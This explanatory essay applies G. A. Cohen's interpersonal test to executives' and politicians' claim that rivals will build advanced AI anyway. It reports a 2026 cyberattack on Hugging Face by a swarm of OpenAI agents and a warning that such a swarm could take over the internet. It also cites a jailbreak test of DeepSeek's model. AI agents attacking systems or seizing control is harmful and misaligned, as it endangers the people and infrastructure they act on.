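# The interpersonal test and the "others will build it anyway" argument for racing in AI

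## What does "others will build it anyway" mean, and who says it?

The race argument is that a company or country should build advanced artificial intelligence quickly because its rivals will build it anyway. Executives, scientists and politicians have made this argument in some form since at least 2015, often about technology they themselves call dangerous. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1941–2009) devised the interpersonal test in his work on taxes and inequality, but it also bears on arguments of this kind. An argument for a policy passes the test if it still justifies the policy when the speaker is someone whose own choices make the argument's premises true.

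Only a few organisations can build the most capable systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (which Elon Musk started as xAI) in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China competition, China is the only other country with well-funded laboratories trying to build frontier systems, and the best American systems are at least several months ahead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and has a stake in how people see them, but press reports also name these two countries as the leaders. The "others" who will build it anyway are therefore a small number of identifiable organisations whose leaders are publicly known.

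The heads of several of these companies think their products could do enormous harm. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed to a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own). He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects several executives' estimates of the odds of worse outcomes. Amodei put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for human extinction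 within a year of something like human-level AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the work should stop, note that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. They concede that the AI figures are guesses. Even so, people who keep working on AI when they guess the chance of catastrophe is one in ten owe others a reason for continuing.

Building AI quickly adds to the danger because a company that fears a rival has less time for testing. Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs catch up, Chinese and American companies will feel pressure to release models before taking prudent safety measures. Below, "racer" means a company or state that builds quickly despite this danger and gives its rivals as the reason.

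### The argument in premises

Written out, the race argument has a moral premise, a prediction and a conclusion:

1. If our rivals will build advanced AI whatever we do, we should build it quickly ourselves.
2. Our rivals will build advanced AI whatever we do.
3. Therefore we should build it quickly ourselves.

The conclusion follows from the first two lines, so a critic has to reject one of them. Line 2, the minor premise, is a factual claim about what rivals would do if we stopped. We can easily check that they are building now, but their present spending is only weak evidence of what they would do in that case.

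"Whatever we do" can also be read narrowly or broadly. A speaker may mean that rivals would carry on if we stopped alone and asked for nothing in return, or that they would carry on whatever we tried, including a treaty with inspectors. The first claim is much easier to believe, but only the second rules out an agreement. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks (systems that learn skills by analysing data) underlies today's AI, gave a reason for the second. He told The New York Times (2023) that a global agreement might be impossible because, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody can know whether a company or country is working on the technology in secret.

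Most of the disagreement is over line 1, though it is easy to miss. People accept that line for at least three different reasons, and each reason needs different support to justify the conclusion "so we should race".

### "Somebody else would have"

Hinton gave the best-known short form of the first reason in the same interview, published on May 1, 2023. He had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." This is the replaceability claim, that one developer's withdrawal changes little because another would do the same work. Hinton applied it to his own past work, when he no longer worked for a company in the race, and he named no specific rival. In earlier years, when people asked how he could work on something potentially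 dangerous, he gave a different answer. He would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb, and say that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it.

Hinton accepted something very like the minor premise, but he did not conclude that anyone should race. He saw no sense in the six-month pause that more than 1,000 technologists had called for that spring, because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", as Fortune (2023) quoted him from a radio interview. But he also told the newspaper that the companies should not scale their systems up further until they understood whether they could control them.

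If the same systems will arrive at the same time with or without us, neither stopping nor continuing does any good. By itself, then, the replaceability claim shows at most that we may take part. To conclude that we should, a speaker has to name some gain from taking part and assume that doing a harmful thing oneself is no worse than leaving it to someone else. The replacement must also be close to perfect. If the next developer would need an extra year, our withdrawal would delay the systems by a year.

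The claim can be made at any scale, which is part of its appeal. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger but reasons that OpenAI would go ahead without them, and that if OpenAI shut down, Google would go ahead. Countries can reason the same way about each other. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this reasoning explains most of what the laboratories do, and give more weight to optimism and to getting used to risk.

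The argument also needs some gain from taking part, and Musk openly offers a personal preference. In June 2025, in remarks that *Making Sense of the Death Race* reproduces, he said that he had dragged his feet on AI for years because he did not want to make *The Terminator* real. He said he then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he could "either be a spectator or a participant", and he preferred to participate. Musk thought AI would most likely turn out well, but he wanted to be there to see it even if it did not, as Hetzner (2025) reported the following month in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*.

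Musk was already in the race by then; OpenAI's published timeline of its dispute with him dates his founding of xAI to March 2023. Yet in these remarks he speaks only of an "it" that is happening, and never of his rivals as "they" or "we". He spoke similarly on a podcast, saying, "If I could, I would certainly slow down AI and robotics, but I can't", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's 'AI Nightmares'*. Musk can set the pace of his own company, which is part of what he was describing, even though he cannot set the pace of the whole industry.

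### "Someone other than Google"

The second reason appears earlier in the record. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a newsletter post by Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the email from public records. Altman suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and that December he, Musk and others announced OpenAI.

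In two sentences, Altman goes from treating the arrival of AI as fixed to making the better-us claim, that it is better for the speaker than for a rival to build the technology first. These claims are compatible only if our choices don't affect whether AI arrives but do much to determine who builds it. Altman was not yet racing when he wrote the email, which argues for joining the race. Google is plainly a "they" in it, and Musk used that pronoun in February 2016, when he wrote to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman about Google's laboratory DeepMind: "If they win, it will be really bad news". The "humanity" that nobody can stop is an odder case, since it includes the two men discussing whether to join in.

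The rival named in this argument has since changed. Yudkowsky and Soares report that AI researchers who have to explain themselves now tend to answer that China will do it first, and they object that nobody said this when OpenAI began. The 2015 email supports their point, since it does not mention China, but it also shows that the race argument predates OpenAI, with Google as the rival.

Amodei gave a much fuller version of the prediction in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of powerful AI. He called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", partly because the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. Even if every company in the democratic world stopped or slowed, "by mutual agreement or regulatory decree", he wrote, "authoritarian countries would simply keep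 going". Given the economic and military value of AI and the lack of any means of enforcement, he did not see how "we could possibly convince them to stop". Amodei runs one of the companies in the race, and he has since written two essays in favour of pacing development. In the January essay, his "we" includes his commercial rivals OpenAI and Google, which might conceivably agree to slow down, and excludes only the authoritarian states.

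Four months later Anthropic applied the better-us claim to whole countries. Its policy paper argues that the political system where the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for its use, and that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and to watch and control people in Xinjiang. The paper also reports that, as of the year before, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. It cites an American government centre's test of a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards), in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for American reference models. This evidence does support the claim, but it concerns misuse by customers rather than loss of control over the system, it comes from one side of the contest, and the DeepSeek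 model dates from 2025.

The minor premise in Anthropic's paper is also weaker than the word "anyway" suggests. The paper takes the ambition of China's leaders as given, but not their progress. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened export controls on advanced chips and stopped Chinese firms from copying American models.

Suppose that the speaker really is the more careful developer. That still does not settle whether the speaker should race, because racing has to make the speaker more likely to get there first, and the added danger of a faster contest must not eat up the benefit. Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Say a rival working without competition would bring a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and we would bring 10 percent. If we enter and have an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 15 percent, halfway between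 the two. But now let the competition make both sides hurry, so that each risk rises by half, to 30 percent for the rival and 15 percent for us. The overall risk becomes 22.5 percent, which is worse than if we had stayed out. In general, with *q* as our chance of winning, entry reduces the risk only if

*q* × (our risk when racing) + (1 − *q*) × (rival's risk when racing) < (rival's risk without us).

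In this example, entering the race is a mistake even though we are twice as careful as the rival. Anyone who argues that we should race because it is better for us to build AI than for a rival to build it needs an estimate of how much risk the race itself adds, and none of the statements above includes one.

### "We will lose our edge"

In the politicians' version, the speaker's own side will suffer if it falls behind. This argument does not depend on that side being the better custodian of AI.

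On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium on CNN, saying "China will overlap us", as quoted in Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). Two days later he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for the security of every American family, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Neither man builds AI, but both speak for a state whose companies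 do, and both defend the pace by pointing to a rival. In their version of the argument, the United States is the racer and China is "they".

Trump and Johnson disagree about how dangerous AI is, so Johnson needs the argument more than Trump does. On September 14 Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and described China as the only party happy about efforts to limit AI. If he is right about the risk, racing is ordinary industrial competition and needs little defence. Johnson accepted that the country needs some guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", so he has to explain why the risk is worth running. His explanation is that America would otherwise lose its edge.

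Johnson's argument needs more support. The United States would lose its lead only if a pause lasted longer than the lead. A shorter pause would shrink the lead, and he would have to show that this is bad enough to outweigh the extra safety. He would also have to show that a country may protect itself by a policy that endangers people in other countries, who gain nothing from America's lead. His other remarks that week fit the argument poorly. He said that the companies can regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should." But a slowdown would shrink the lead over China just as much if the companies chose it as if Congress required it.

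Rivals might also make a deal. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2024) argued that claims of technological inevitability are mostly exaggerated. He made a partial exception for national security, because he thought the worry about falling behind a rival's autonomous weapons had real force. But he complained that people who give in completely to this worry stop looking for ways to work with adversaries on limits, and forget the poorer countries where the major powers might use such weapons. Johnson rejected a transnational agency for AI, yet he was sure that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, needed to "make commitments to one another". If such commitments could hold, then what China does depends partly on what the United States does, and it is too strong to say that China will build AI "whatever we do".

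### Does it matter who is speaking?

Nearly all of these speakers describe their rivals as "they", "somebody else" or a process that is simply happening, and not as part of the conversation. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, came closer to including himself in March 2023 when he called the proposed pause "sort of a collective action problem", a situation in which each party does what suits it and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, spoke in September 2026 of people in China "looking at the same problems as we are" and hoped that they too would decide to slow down. Eleven years after his email about Google, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

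Eisikovits advises readers to notice who calls a technology inevitable and why, since companies that make money from AI have an interest in people believing it. This is sound advice about whom to trust, but it doesn't help with a speaker whose prediction is sincere and correct. A kidnapper who tells parents why they should pay the ransom may get every fact right, and the parents may have excellent reason to pay, yet it is strange for him to be the one making the argument. Similarly, a racer who says that others will build it anyway is one of those others from each rival's point of view. The question is whether it still matters who makes the argument if everything the racer says about its rivals is true.

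## How does Cohen's interpersonal test work?

How good an argument is can depend on who makes it. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, gave the example of a Californian driver who has just turned right on a red light where this is illegal. A bystander can say that we should not blame the driver, who does not know the rules are different there. The driver can't say this, although it is true, because anyone who can say it already knows the rule. In another example, two people want the same fishing rod, one for fun and one to catch a meal. The hungry person may give way because the other takes disappointment so badly. It would be much less attractive for the sensitive person to claim the rod for that reason.

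These examples prepared the audience for a kind of case that Cohen thought important in politics, in which the speaker's own choices make one of the argument's premises true. In these lectures, given at Stanford University, he criticised a popular defence of low taxes on high incomes. The first chapter of his book *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) is essentially a reprint of the lectures, according to *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (Bertram, 2009).

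### The kidnapper's argument

Suppose that a man is holding a child for ransom and a friend of the family advises the parents. Like the race argument, the friend's advice has a moral premise, a prediction and a conclusion:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. The kidnapper will return this child only if its parents pay him.
3. Therefore the parents should pay him.

Cohen recognised that there are reasons against paying. A ransom may encourage more kidnapping, and whoever pays it gives in to a vile threat. But because so much is at stake he thought that parents are often right to pay, and a friend who tells them so does nothing wrong. Then the kidnapper telephones and makes the argument himself:

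1. Children should be with their parents.
2. I will return your child only if you pay me.
3. Therefore you should pay me.

When the kidnapper makes the argument instead of the parents' friend, only the pronouns change. The moral premise and the prediction are the same, and the conclusion follows just as well. The parents have as much reason to pay as they did when their friend was speaking, but the kidnapper disgraces himself by making the argument.

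The parents can ask anyone who uses the argument for evidence that the minor premise is true, and the friend might explain why the kidnapper seems to mean what he says. But they can also ask the kidnapper why he has *made* the premise true, which would make no sense to ask the friend. The kidnapper has decided that the child won't go home without a ransom, and he owes the parents a justification for that decision but has none to give. Holbo (2009) pointed out in *Justice For We But Not For Me!* that nobody forced the kidnapper to threaten anyone, so he can't treat the kidnapping as something that just happened.

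Cohen thought the kidnapper's main offence is holding a child for money, rather than making the argument. He may even help the parents by speaking, since they might not otherwise know how to get the child back. Cohen still thought the kidnapper should be ashamed to make the argument, because he is the one who makes its minor premise true.

Vrousalis (2012), in *Jazz Bands, Camping Trips and Decommodification*, noted that Cohen never quite settled how these two things are connected. The kidnapping example suggests that something is wrong with the speech only if the speaker has done an injustice. But Vrousalis also discussed a passage from Cohen's last book, *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), about a rich man who has to take the bus one day because his wife needs the car. The man came by his advantages fairly, but Cohen thought that he could not reasonably complain about the bus to a poor passenger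 who rides it every day. On this view, a speaker who has done a particular listener no injustice may still be unable to say something decently to that listener.

The race argument differs from the kidnapper's because its minor premise is about what rivals will do rather than the arguer's own actions. The comparison therefore holds only to the extent that the racer's own choices help make that prediction true.

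### Comprehensive justification and the test

Most arguments for public policies include a prediction about how people will behave. A government that proposes a housing scheme, for example, has to predict how landlords and tenants will respond. Cohen said that a policy has a *comprehensive justification* only if the people whose behaviour its supporters predict are justified in behaving that way. "We should do A because they will do B" may be a good reason for us to do A, but it is a comprehensive justification only if they are also justified in doing B. So the parents have a justification for paying the ransom, but not a comprehensive one.

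This is a demanding standard, and many sensible policies do not meet it. Laws that punish crime fail it because the case for them depends on predicting that some people will otherwise commit crimes. Cohen thought it harmless that such laws lack a comprehensive justification. All is not well with a society that needs them, but it may be quite right to have them.

The *interpersonal test* is a way to check whether an argument for a policy could supply a comprehensive justification. We imagine any member of a society giving the argument to any other member. The argument passes if it can justify the policy whoever is speaking and whoever is listening, and it fails if there is even one pair for whom it can't do so because of who they are. In practice, we don't have to check every pair. We pick a speaker from the group whose behaviour the argument predicts, and often a listener who is worse off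 because of that behaviour.

An argument could fail the test in several ways, including tactlessness, but Cohen pursued only one. In that case, the speaker can't meet a demand for justification that would not arise if someone else were speaking. The kidnapper fails in this way when the parents ask why he won't let the child go.

A *justificatory community* is a set of people who accept comprehensive justification as a norm among themselves. If a policy depends on what some of them will do, the others may properly ask them to justify doing it, and the community is weakened if they can't. The norm can survive some breaches. Cohen compared it to friendship, which can survive some unfriendly acts but can't last if the friends never treat each other as friends. An argument for a policy meets this norm, for the people it mentions, only if it passes the interpersonal test.

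People might also refuse to answer. The argument does not necessarily fail the test then, because they may have a good justification that they choose not to give. But if they refuse because they think they owe the others no explanation, they put themselves outside the community on that issue. Cohen says we then have to treat them like Martians, whose behaviour we may predict and prepare for without expecting to discuss it with them. Vrousalis took this passage to mean that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for justificatory community.

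### The bankers of Zurich

Foreign bankers once had much the same status in British politics as the Martians. When Harold Wilson was prime minister, people defended some economic policies by saying that international bankers, the so-called gnomes of Zurich, would punish the country for doing anything else. Cohen observed that even those who may have thought the bankers should behave differently would not have thought it appropriate for the British government to call on them to do so. The bankers were foreigners whom economic policy had to placate. Cohen thought this attitude out of place towards members of one's own community, whose demands should be met because they are justified, without any need to placate those who make unjustified ones.

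The definitions do not settle who ought to be in community with whom. Cohen noted that some people see no reason for rich and poor in the same country to form a justificatory community, while others would include all human beings. If the community includes everyone, an argument that rich countries give to poor ones should also pass the test. He also considered a confrontation between Moscow's generals and Lithuania's independence movement, in which each side could use the other's kind of argument. His own view, which he did not defend, was that a society is less democratic if its members make policy around conduct that some of them can't justify to the rest.

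This open question matters for the race argument because Americans who make that argument usually treat China as Wilson's government treated the bankers. They predict what China will do and plan around it, and rarely think of asking China to justify it. If they treated another American company this way, they would give up any claim to be in community with it.

### The rich and the top rate of tax

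The argument that Cohen really wanted to test was about income tax. In March 1988 Nigel Lawson, Margaret Thatcher's finance minister, cut Britain's top rate from 60 to 40 percent, and the opposition Labour Party later proposed what amounted to a return to the old rate. Defenders of the cut could reply with what Cohen called the incentive argument:

1. Economic inequality is justified when it makes the worst-off people better off.
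2. When the top rate is 40 percent, talented rich people produce more than they do at 60 percent, and the worst-off people are better off as a result.
3. Therefore the government should not put the top rate back up to 60 percent.

The moral premise comes from the American philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which holds that inequalities are just if they benefit the worst off. Cohen accepted a version of this principle and chose not to dispute the minor premise, though he knew that many on the left thought it false. It did not matter to him whether the poor gain because the state collects more tax or because the rich create more jobs. Granting both premises let him ask what might still be wrong with the argument even if they are true.

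Cohen then imagined a group of highly paid managers and professionals making the argument to low-paid workers, unemployed people and others who depend on state welfare. The managers say that public policy should make the worst-off people better off, and that their listeners are those people. If taxes on the managers go up, they will work less hard and their listeners will be poorer, so those taxes should stay where they are. A poor listener can ask why the managers would work less, since they would still be much richer than the poor if they kept working as hard at a 60 percent tax rate.

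The managers can't answer that the inequality is necessary to help the poor, because they make it necessary themselves and the listener is asking why.

It also doesn't help the managers to say that they are not threatening anyone, which Cohen was willing to accept. Many philosophers hold that a speaker is merely giving a warning if he would carry out his intention even if announcing it gave him no leverage. By that definition, a kidnapper who likes children and would prefer to keep this one if nobody pays is also merely giving a warning, but the parents can still ask him to justify his intention.

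### Unable or unwilling?

All of this assumes that the managers could work as hard at 60 percent and choose not to. If they could not, the minor premise would be true whatever they chose, and they would not be making it true the way the kidnapper does.

Cohen considered two reasons why managers might be unable to work as hard for less. The first is that executives in demanding jobs may need expensive leisure to recover. He replied that they could still afford whatever luxuries they really need after paying tax at 60 percent. The second, more serious reason is that people may be unable to drive themselves so hard without the prospect of high pay. Cohen thought there was a little truth in this, but he attributed it to habit and to rich people's belief that they have a right to high pay. Habits can change, at least over generations, and managers can't appeal to that belief if they have chosen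 to defend their incomes without claiming a right to them.

In the seminar after the lectures, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that people cannot summon some motives at will. A runner may need competition to achieve his fastest times, and money might work in a similar way. Cohen accepted the criticism and admitted he had not shown that a large society could get the same effort from talented people without paying them much more than others. He said that showing it would require a realistic account of what motivates people. His verdict on the tax case therefore depends partly on a psychological claim that he believed but could not prove. The test itself does not depend on that claim, because it only requires us to find out whether the speaker has a choice.

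No single manager makes the minor premise true, because the poor lose out only if many of the rich work less. Cohen answered that one member of a large band of kidnappers could make the same excuse.

### Standard, bluff and special-burden cases

People who choose to work less may still have a good reason. To tell whether they do, Cohen looked at how the rich would rank three combinations of work and tax: working as hard as they do now at a 40 percent tax rate, working just as hard at 60 percent, and working less at 60 percent.

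An invented example shows how everyone else fares in each case. A manager earns £200,000 a year and, to keep the sums simple, pays the top rate of tax on all of it. At 40 percent she pays £80,000 and keeps £120,000. If the rate rises to 60 percent and she works just as hard, she pays £120,000 and keeps £80,000. If she instead cuts back and earns £120,000, she pays £72,000 and keeps £48,000. As under Cohen's assumptions, people who depend on her taxes do best if the rate rises and she works just as hard, second best if the rate stays at 40 percent, and worst if the rate rises and she cuts back.

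The managers rank the options differently. They all like the present arrangement best, which Cohen showed from their behaviour. At 40 percent they are free to work less but don't, so they prefer working hard at 40 percent to working less at 40 percent. They would also rather work less at 40 percent than work less at 60, because it pays better. So they prefer working hard at 40 percent to working less at 60. Cohen's three cases differ in how the managers rank the remaining options.

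| Case | How the rich rank the options, best first | If they worked just as hard at 60 percent | What this means for the incentive argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Hard work at 40%; less work at 60%; hard work at 60% | They would still be much better off than others | The minor premise is true, and the rich owe the poor a justification |
| Bluff | Hard work at 40%; hard work at 60%; less work at 60% | This is what they would really do | The minor premise is false |
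| Special burden | Hard work at 40%; less work at 60%; hard work at 60% | They would be worse off than others | The rich have a good answer |

A manager is bluffing if she says she would work less after a tax rise, hoping to influence the vote, when she enjoys her work or loves money so much that she would carry on as before. The argument then fails because its factual premise is false, and the interpersonal test is not needed.

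Cohen's special-burden case covers people such as overworked surgeons, whose lives would be miserable if high pay did not make up for their workload. If a poor person asks such a surgeon why she would work less at 60 percent, she can say that working as much at that rate would leave her worse off than the person asking. Strictly speaking, she is denying that there is an inequality rather than justifying one, because she counts what she has to do for the money as well as the money itself. Cohen thought that few of the rich were in this position, because most highly paid jobs are also more fulfilling than ordinary ones. In a review of Cohen's book, also titled *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, Mandle (2009) could not tell whether the burdens had to be objective ones, such as stress, or whether it was enough for the worker to dislike the job.

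The surgeon and the standard manager have the same preferences, and both would respond to the tax rise by working less, so predicting their behaviour would not distinguish them. They differ in how well off they would be if they chose otherwise. The manager in the invented example could keep £80,000, leave more for people who can't heat their homes, and still be far richer than those people.

### Why the speaker cannot treat the choice as given

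The poor can't control how hard the managers work. When they vote, they can reasonably treat it as a fact that the managers will cut back if the tax rises, which gives them a reason to vote against it. The parents are in the same position when they decide whether to pay the ransom. The managers do control how hard they work, so they can't treat their own cutting back as a fact when they are deciding what to do. As Cohen put it, the poor need a justification for accepting the inequality, while the rich need one for imposing it.

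The poor may also turn the managers down. Cohen thought it was not necessarily irrational to give up some income rather than deal with someone who misuses power, and he pointed to workers who stay on strike so long that they could never recoup the lost wages. Anger can be a reason to refuse the managers because they are people who can answer for what they do, whereas it would be silly to refuse to walk around a mountain out of anger at it.

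The managers might answer that the poor would do the same in their shoes. Cohen suggested that a poor person could reply that neither of them knows this. Even if it were true, it would not make the conduct right, any more than a slave owner justifies slavery by telling a slave that the slave would also have kept slaves if born to it. A better answer is that everyone may give some extra weight to their own interests, even when other people lose by it. Cohen agreed, but he thought that such a modest permission could not justify differences as large as those in Britain at the time. Estlund (1998) objected in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls* that anyone who allows this permission must allow others, such as one to favour one's family. *Incentives, Offers, and Community* (2017) also challenges Cohen, defending incentives that society offers rather than ones that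 the talented demand.

The managers' speech is also somewhat insincere, because if they cared as much about the worst off as their moral premise implies, they would be less inclined to make the minor premise true. Holbo compared this to Moore's paradox. It may be true that it is raining and that Johnny doesn't believe it, but Johnny can't sincerely say, "It's raining, but I don't believe it." Similarly, the incentive argument may be sound even though the people it describes can't sincerely make it.

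In a footnote, Cohen distinguished between being inconsistent and being unable to justify oneself. Suppose the kidnapper drops the premise that children should be with their parents and says instead that parents should pay to get kidnapped children back. He can sincerely believe this and keep kidnapping children without inconsistency, but he still has no answer when the parents ask why he took theirs. The moral premise of the race argument is similar, since it concerns only what to do if rivals are going to build AI. A racer can therefore be sincere and consistent and still have to justify racing.

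### What failure shows

The test uses an imagined speech to assess an argument, not the speaker's character. An economist who gives the incentive argument on television does nothing wrong and may personally disapprove of the rich. But if the rich could not give the argument to the poor, the economist is relying on conduct that some members of society can't justify to others. Cohen reasoned that if the rich can't justify making the minor premise true, they can't use the argument to justify inequality, and neither can anyone else within a community that includes them. Anyone who does use it is in effect describing a society in which rich and poor are not in community with each other, at least where money is concerned.

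None of this shows that the minor premise is false or that a 40 percent top rate is bad policy. The rich may indeed work less at 60 percent, and the poor may suffer as a result. Bertram replied to one reader that tax breaks for the rich might be the right policy in some circumstances, but that we should see them as a compromise between justice and other values.

We learn more from the test about some arguments than others. Nobody needs it to see that a kidnapper is not in community with his victim's parents. Cohen thought it more useful for arguments that people normally state in the third person, because listeners then tend to treat the prediction of how people will behave as background information and do not ask whether those people should behave that way.

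Cohen also limited his objection to what he called *naked* use of the incentive argument, in which the speaker does not claim to deserve high pay or be entitled to it. The managers might add that they deserve high pay because they work hard or contribute a lot. Or they might say, with the philosopher Robert Nozick, that they are entitled to whatever their labour can earn in a free market. They would then have an answer when a poor person asks why they would work less. Cohen rejected these claims, but he did not contend that an argument that includes them fails the test.

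People who make the incentive argument often leave out claims about desert on purpose, because they think the argument is stronger if it requires no controversial view about who deserves what. Against a critic who cares only about the welfare of the poor, it is stronger. But without such claims, the rich can't tell the poor what would justify working less if taxes rose, and the poor are bound to ask. So before we test an argument, we have to know everything the speaker is prepared to add to it.

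### "Academics will go abroad"

In the 1980s and early 1990s, one argument for raising British academics' pay was that they would otherwise leave for better salaries in other countries. Cohen was willing to suppose that they would. But if academics belong to the same community as other British people, those people may ask whether academics ought to leave, given how their decision affects the country. Cohen noticed that many academics who were themselves tempted to leave avoided this question by saying "Academics will go abroad" instead of "We'll go abroad". The prediction is the same, but a listener who hears "we" is much more likely to ask the speaker to justify leaving.

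Bertram was unsure whether such academics would be doing anything wrong. People can belong to more than one community or choose to join another, and it is not obvious why they should owe their work to the one they happen to live in. This is a fair doubt about the answer, but an academic who says "we" can at least discuss it.

Speakers hide their own role when they describe their intentions as facts about the outside world. Cohen imagined rich people telling the poor that everyone has to accept reality, when that reality is what the rich have decided to do. If a poor person complains that the rich demand too much, a bystander can fairly reply, "That has nothing to do with me. The fact is that they do." A rich person would have to say, "That has nothing to do with me. The fact is that we do", which is contradictory because "we" includes the speaker. Musk used similarly impersonal language about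 AI when he said that it was happening whether he did it or not.

A kidnapper would be crazy to tell the parents how sorry he is that, as things stand, their child won't be coming home unless they pay. Rich people can talk the same way without being crazy. Cohen thought that they may honestly lose sight of their own contribution, because each of them makes one choice among millions of similar ones, in a practice so familiar that it seems like a fact of nature. Someone who says that he is *unable* to work harder at least admits that he makes decisions, and only denies that he could make different ones. A rich person who describes the behaviour of the rich as a sociologist would, forgetting that he is one of them, leaves out his own decisions altogether.

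Bertram thought this less strange than Cohen did, because in a society of many millions it does not seem obviously wrong for someone to present findings about taxes and effort as facts outside their control. This point has some merit, since one manager who works harder will not change what the rich as a whole do. But she controls how hard she works, and the findings do not show whether she should work less.

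The detached tone also sounds odd coming from a poor person. Cohen imagined one calmly telling a group of rich people that they will work less if the tax goes up and should therefore vote against it. Some of them might protest that they would at least like to try to work as much as before. If the poor person answers that they probably won't manage it, he is treating them as if they had no control over what they do.

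A rich person can avoid this difficulty if she can truthfully say she would work just as hard at a 60 percent tax rate. She is then predicting only what other people will do, and she can condemn them for it. But Cohen added that if the incentive argument justified unequal pay within a community, the rich could make it in the first person without exempting themselves.

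## Does a developer's own racing help make rivals race?

When the kidnapper says that the child will come home only if the parents pay, he is announcing his own decision. He needs no evidence, because he can make the claim true or false himself. A company that says its rivals will build advanced AI anyway is predicting what other people will do, so it needs evidence and may be wrong. If asked why it made the prediction true, the company can reply that its rivals did, but that is a full answer only if the company did nothing to influence them.

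Cohen's managers make their prediction true by working less when taxes rise. A company can't make the race argument's minor premise true by influencing its rivals, because the premise is that they will build AI *whatever we do*. If a rival is racing partly because we are, the premise is false, even though the rival will race as things stand. If the company has no influence over its rivals, it hasn't made the premise true either.

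A company may also have helped start a race that it can no longer stop. It is then right that others will build the technology anyway, but partly because of its own earlier choices. Such a company is like a kidnapper who has handed the child to a partner he can't control and now advises the parents to pay the partner. The advice may be good, but the parents can still ask him why the partner has their child.

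How far any of this applies to AI companies depends on how much they influence each other. A company might influence its rivals by alarming them, giving them something to copy, or becoming another competitor.

### Alarming a rival

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-known example of one company hurrying another. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and published it in 2017. By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had not released to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within weeks The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. In his interview with the newspaper, Hinton said that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until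 the year before. Google began racing to release its own systems once Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put a chatbot into its search engine and threatened Google's core business.

OpenAI may have been reacting to rivals too. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had worried another company would release a chatbot first.

Google might well have released a chatbot before long even without ChatGPT, since it and other companies already had one. Anthropic had finished a first version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it did not want to set off a race. ChatGPT therefore probably affected when Google released its systems more than whether it built them. This is a smaller effect than starting a race, but the timing matters if a company that hurries tests less.

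Anthropic's decision to wait did not stop OpenAI, but Anthropic did not announce the decision at the time, so its rivals had no public restraint to respond to. The case therefore does not show that restraint is useless.

The evidence is harder to interpret for races between countries. In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, two months after AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later described AlphaGo's victories as China's "Sputnik moment". Officials must have been working on so large a plan before that match, but AlphaGo's 2016 win against a South Korean champion could have influenced them. They also had plenty of economic and military reasons to want the technology.

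Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argued that China does not yet appear bent on being the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They saw neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor any obvious sign in China's public statements and actions that it is trying to beat the United States to such a system. They also quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American-linked organisations and people had constructed almost all of the story that China is in this race. But they warned that China may feel compelled to join if the story becomes widely accepted. In that case, Americans who say that China will race anyway would be helping to cause the race they predict.

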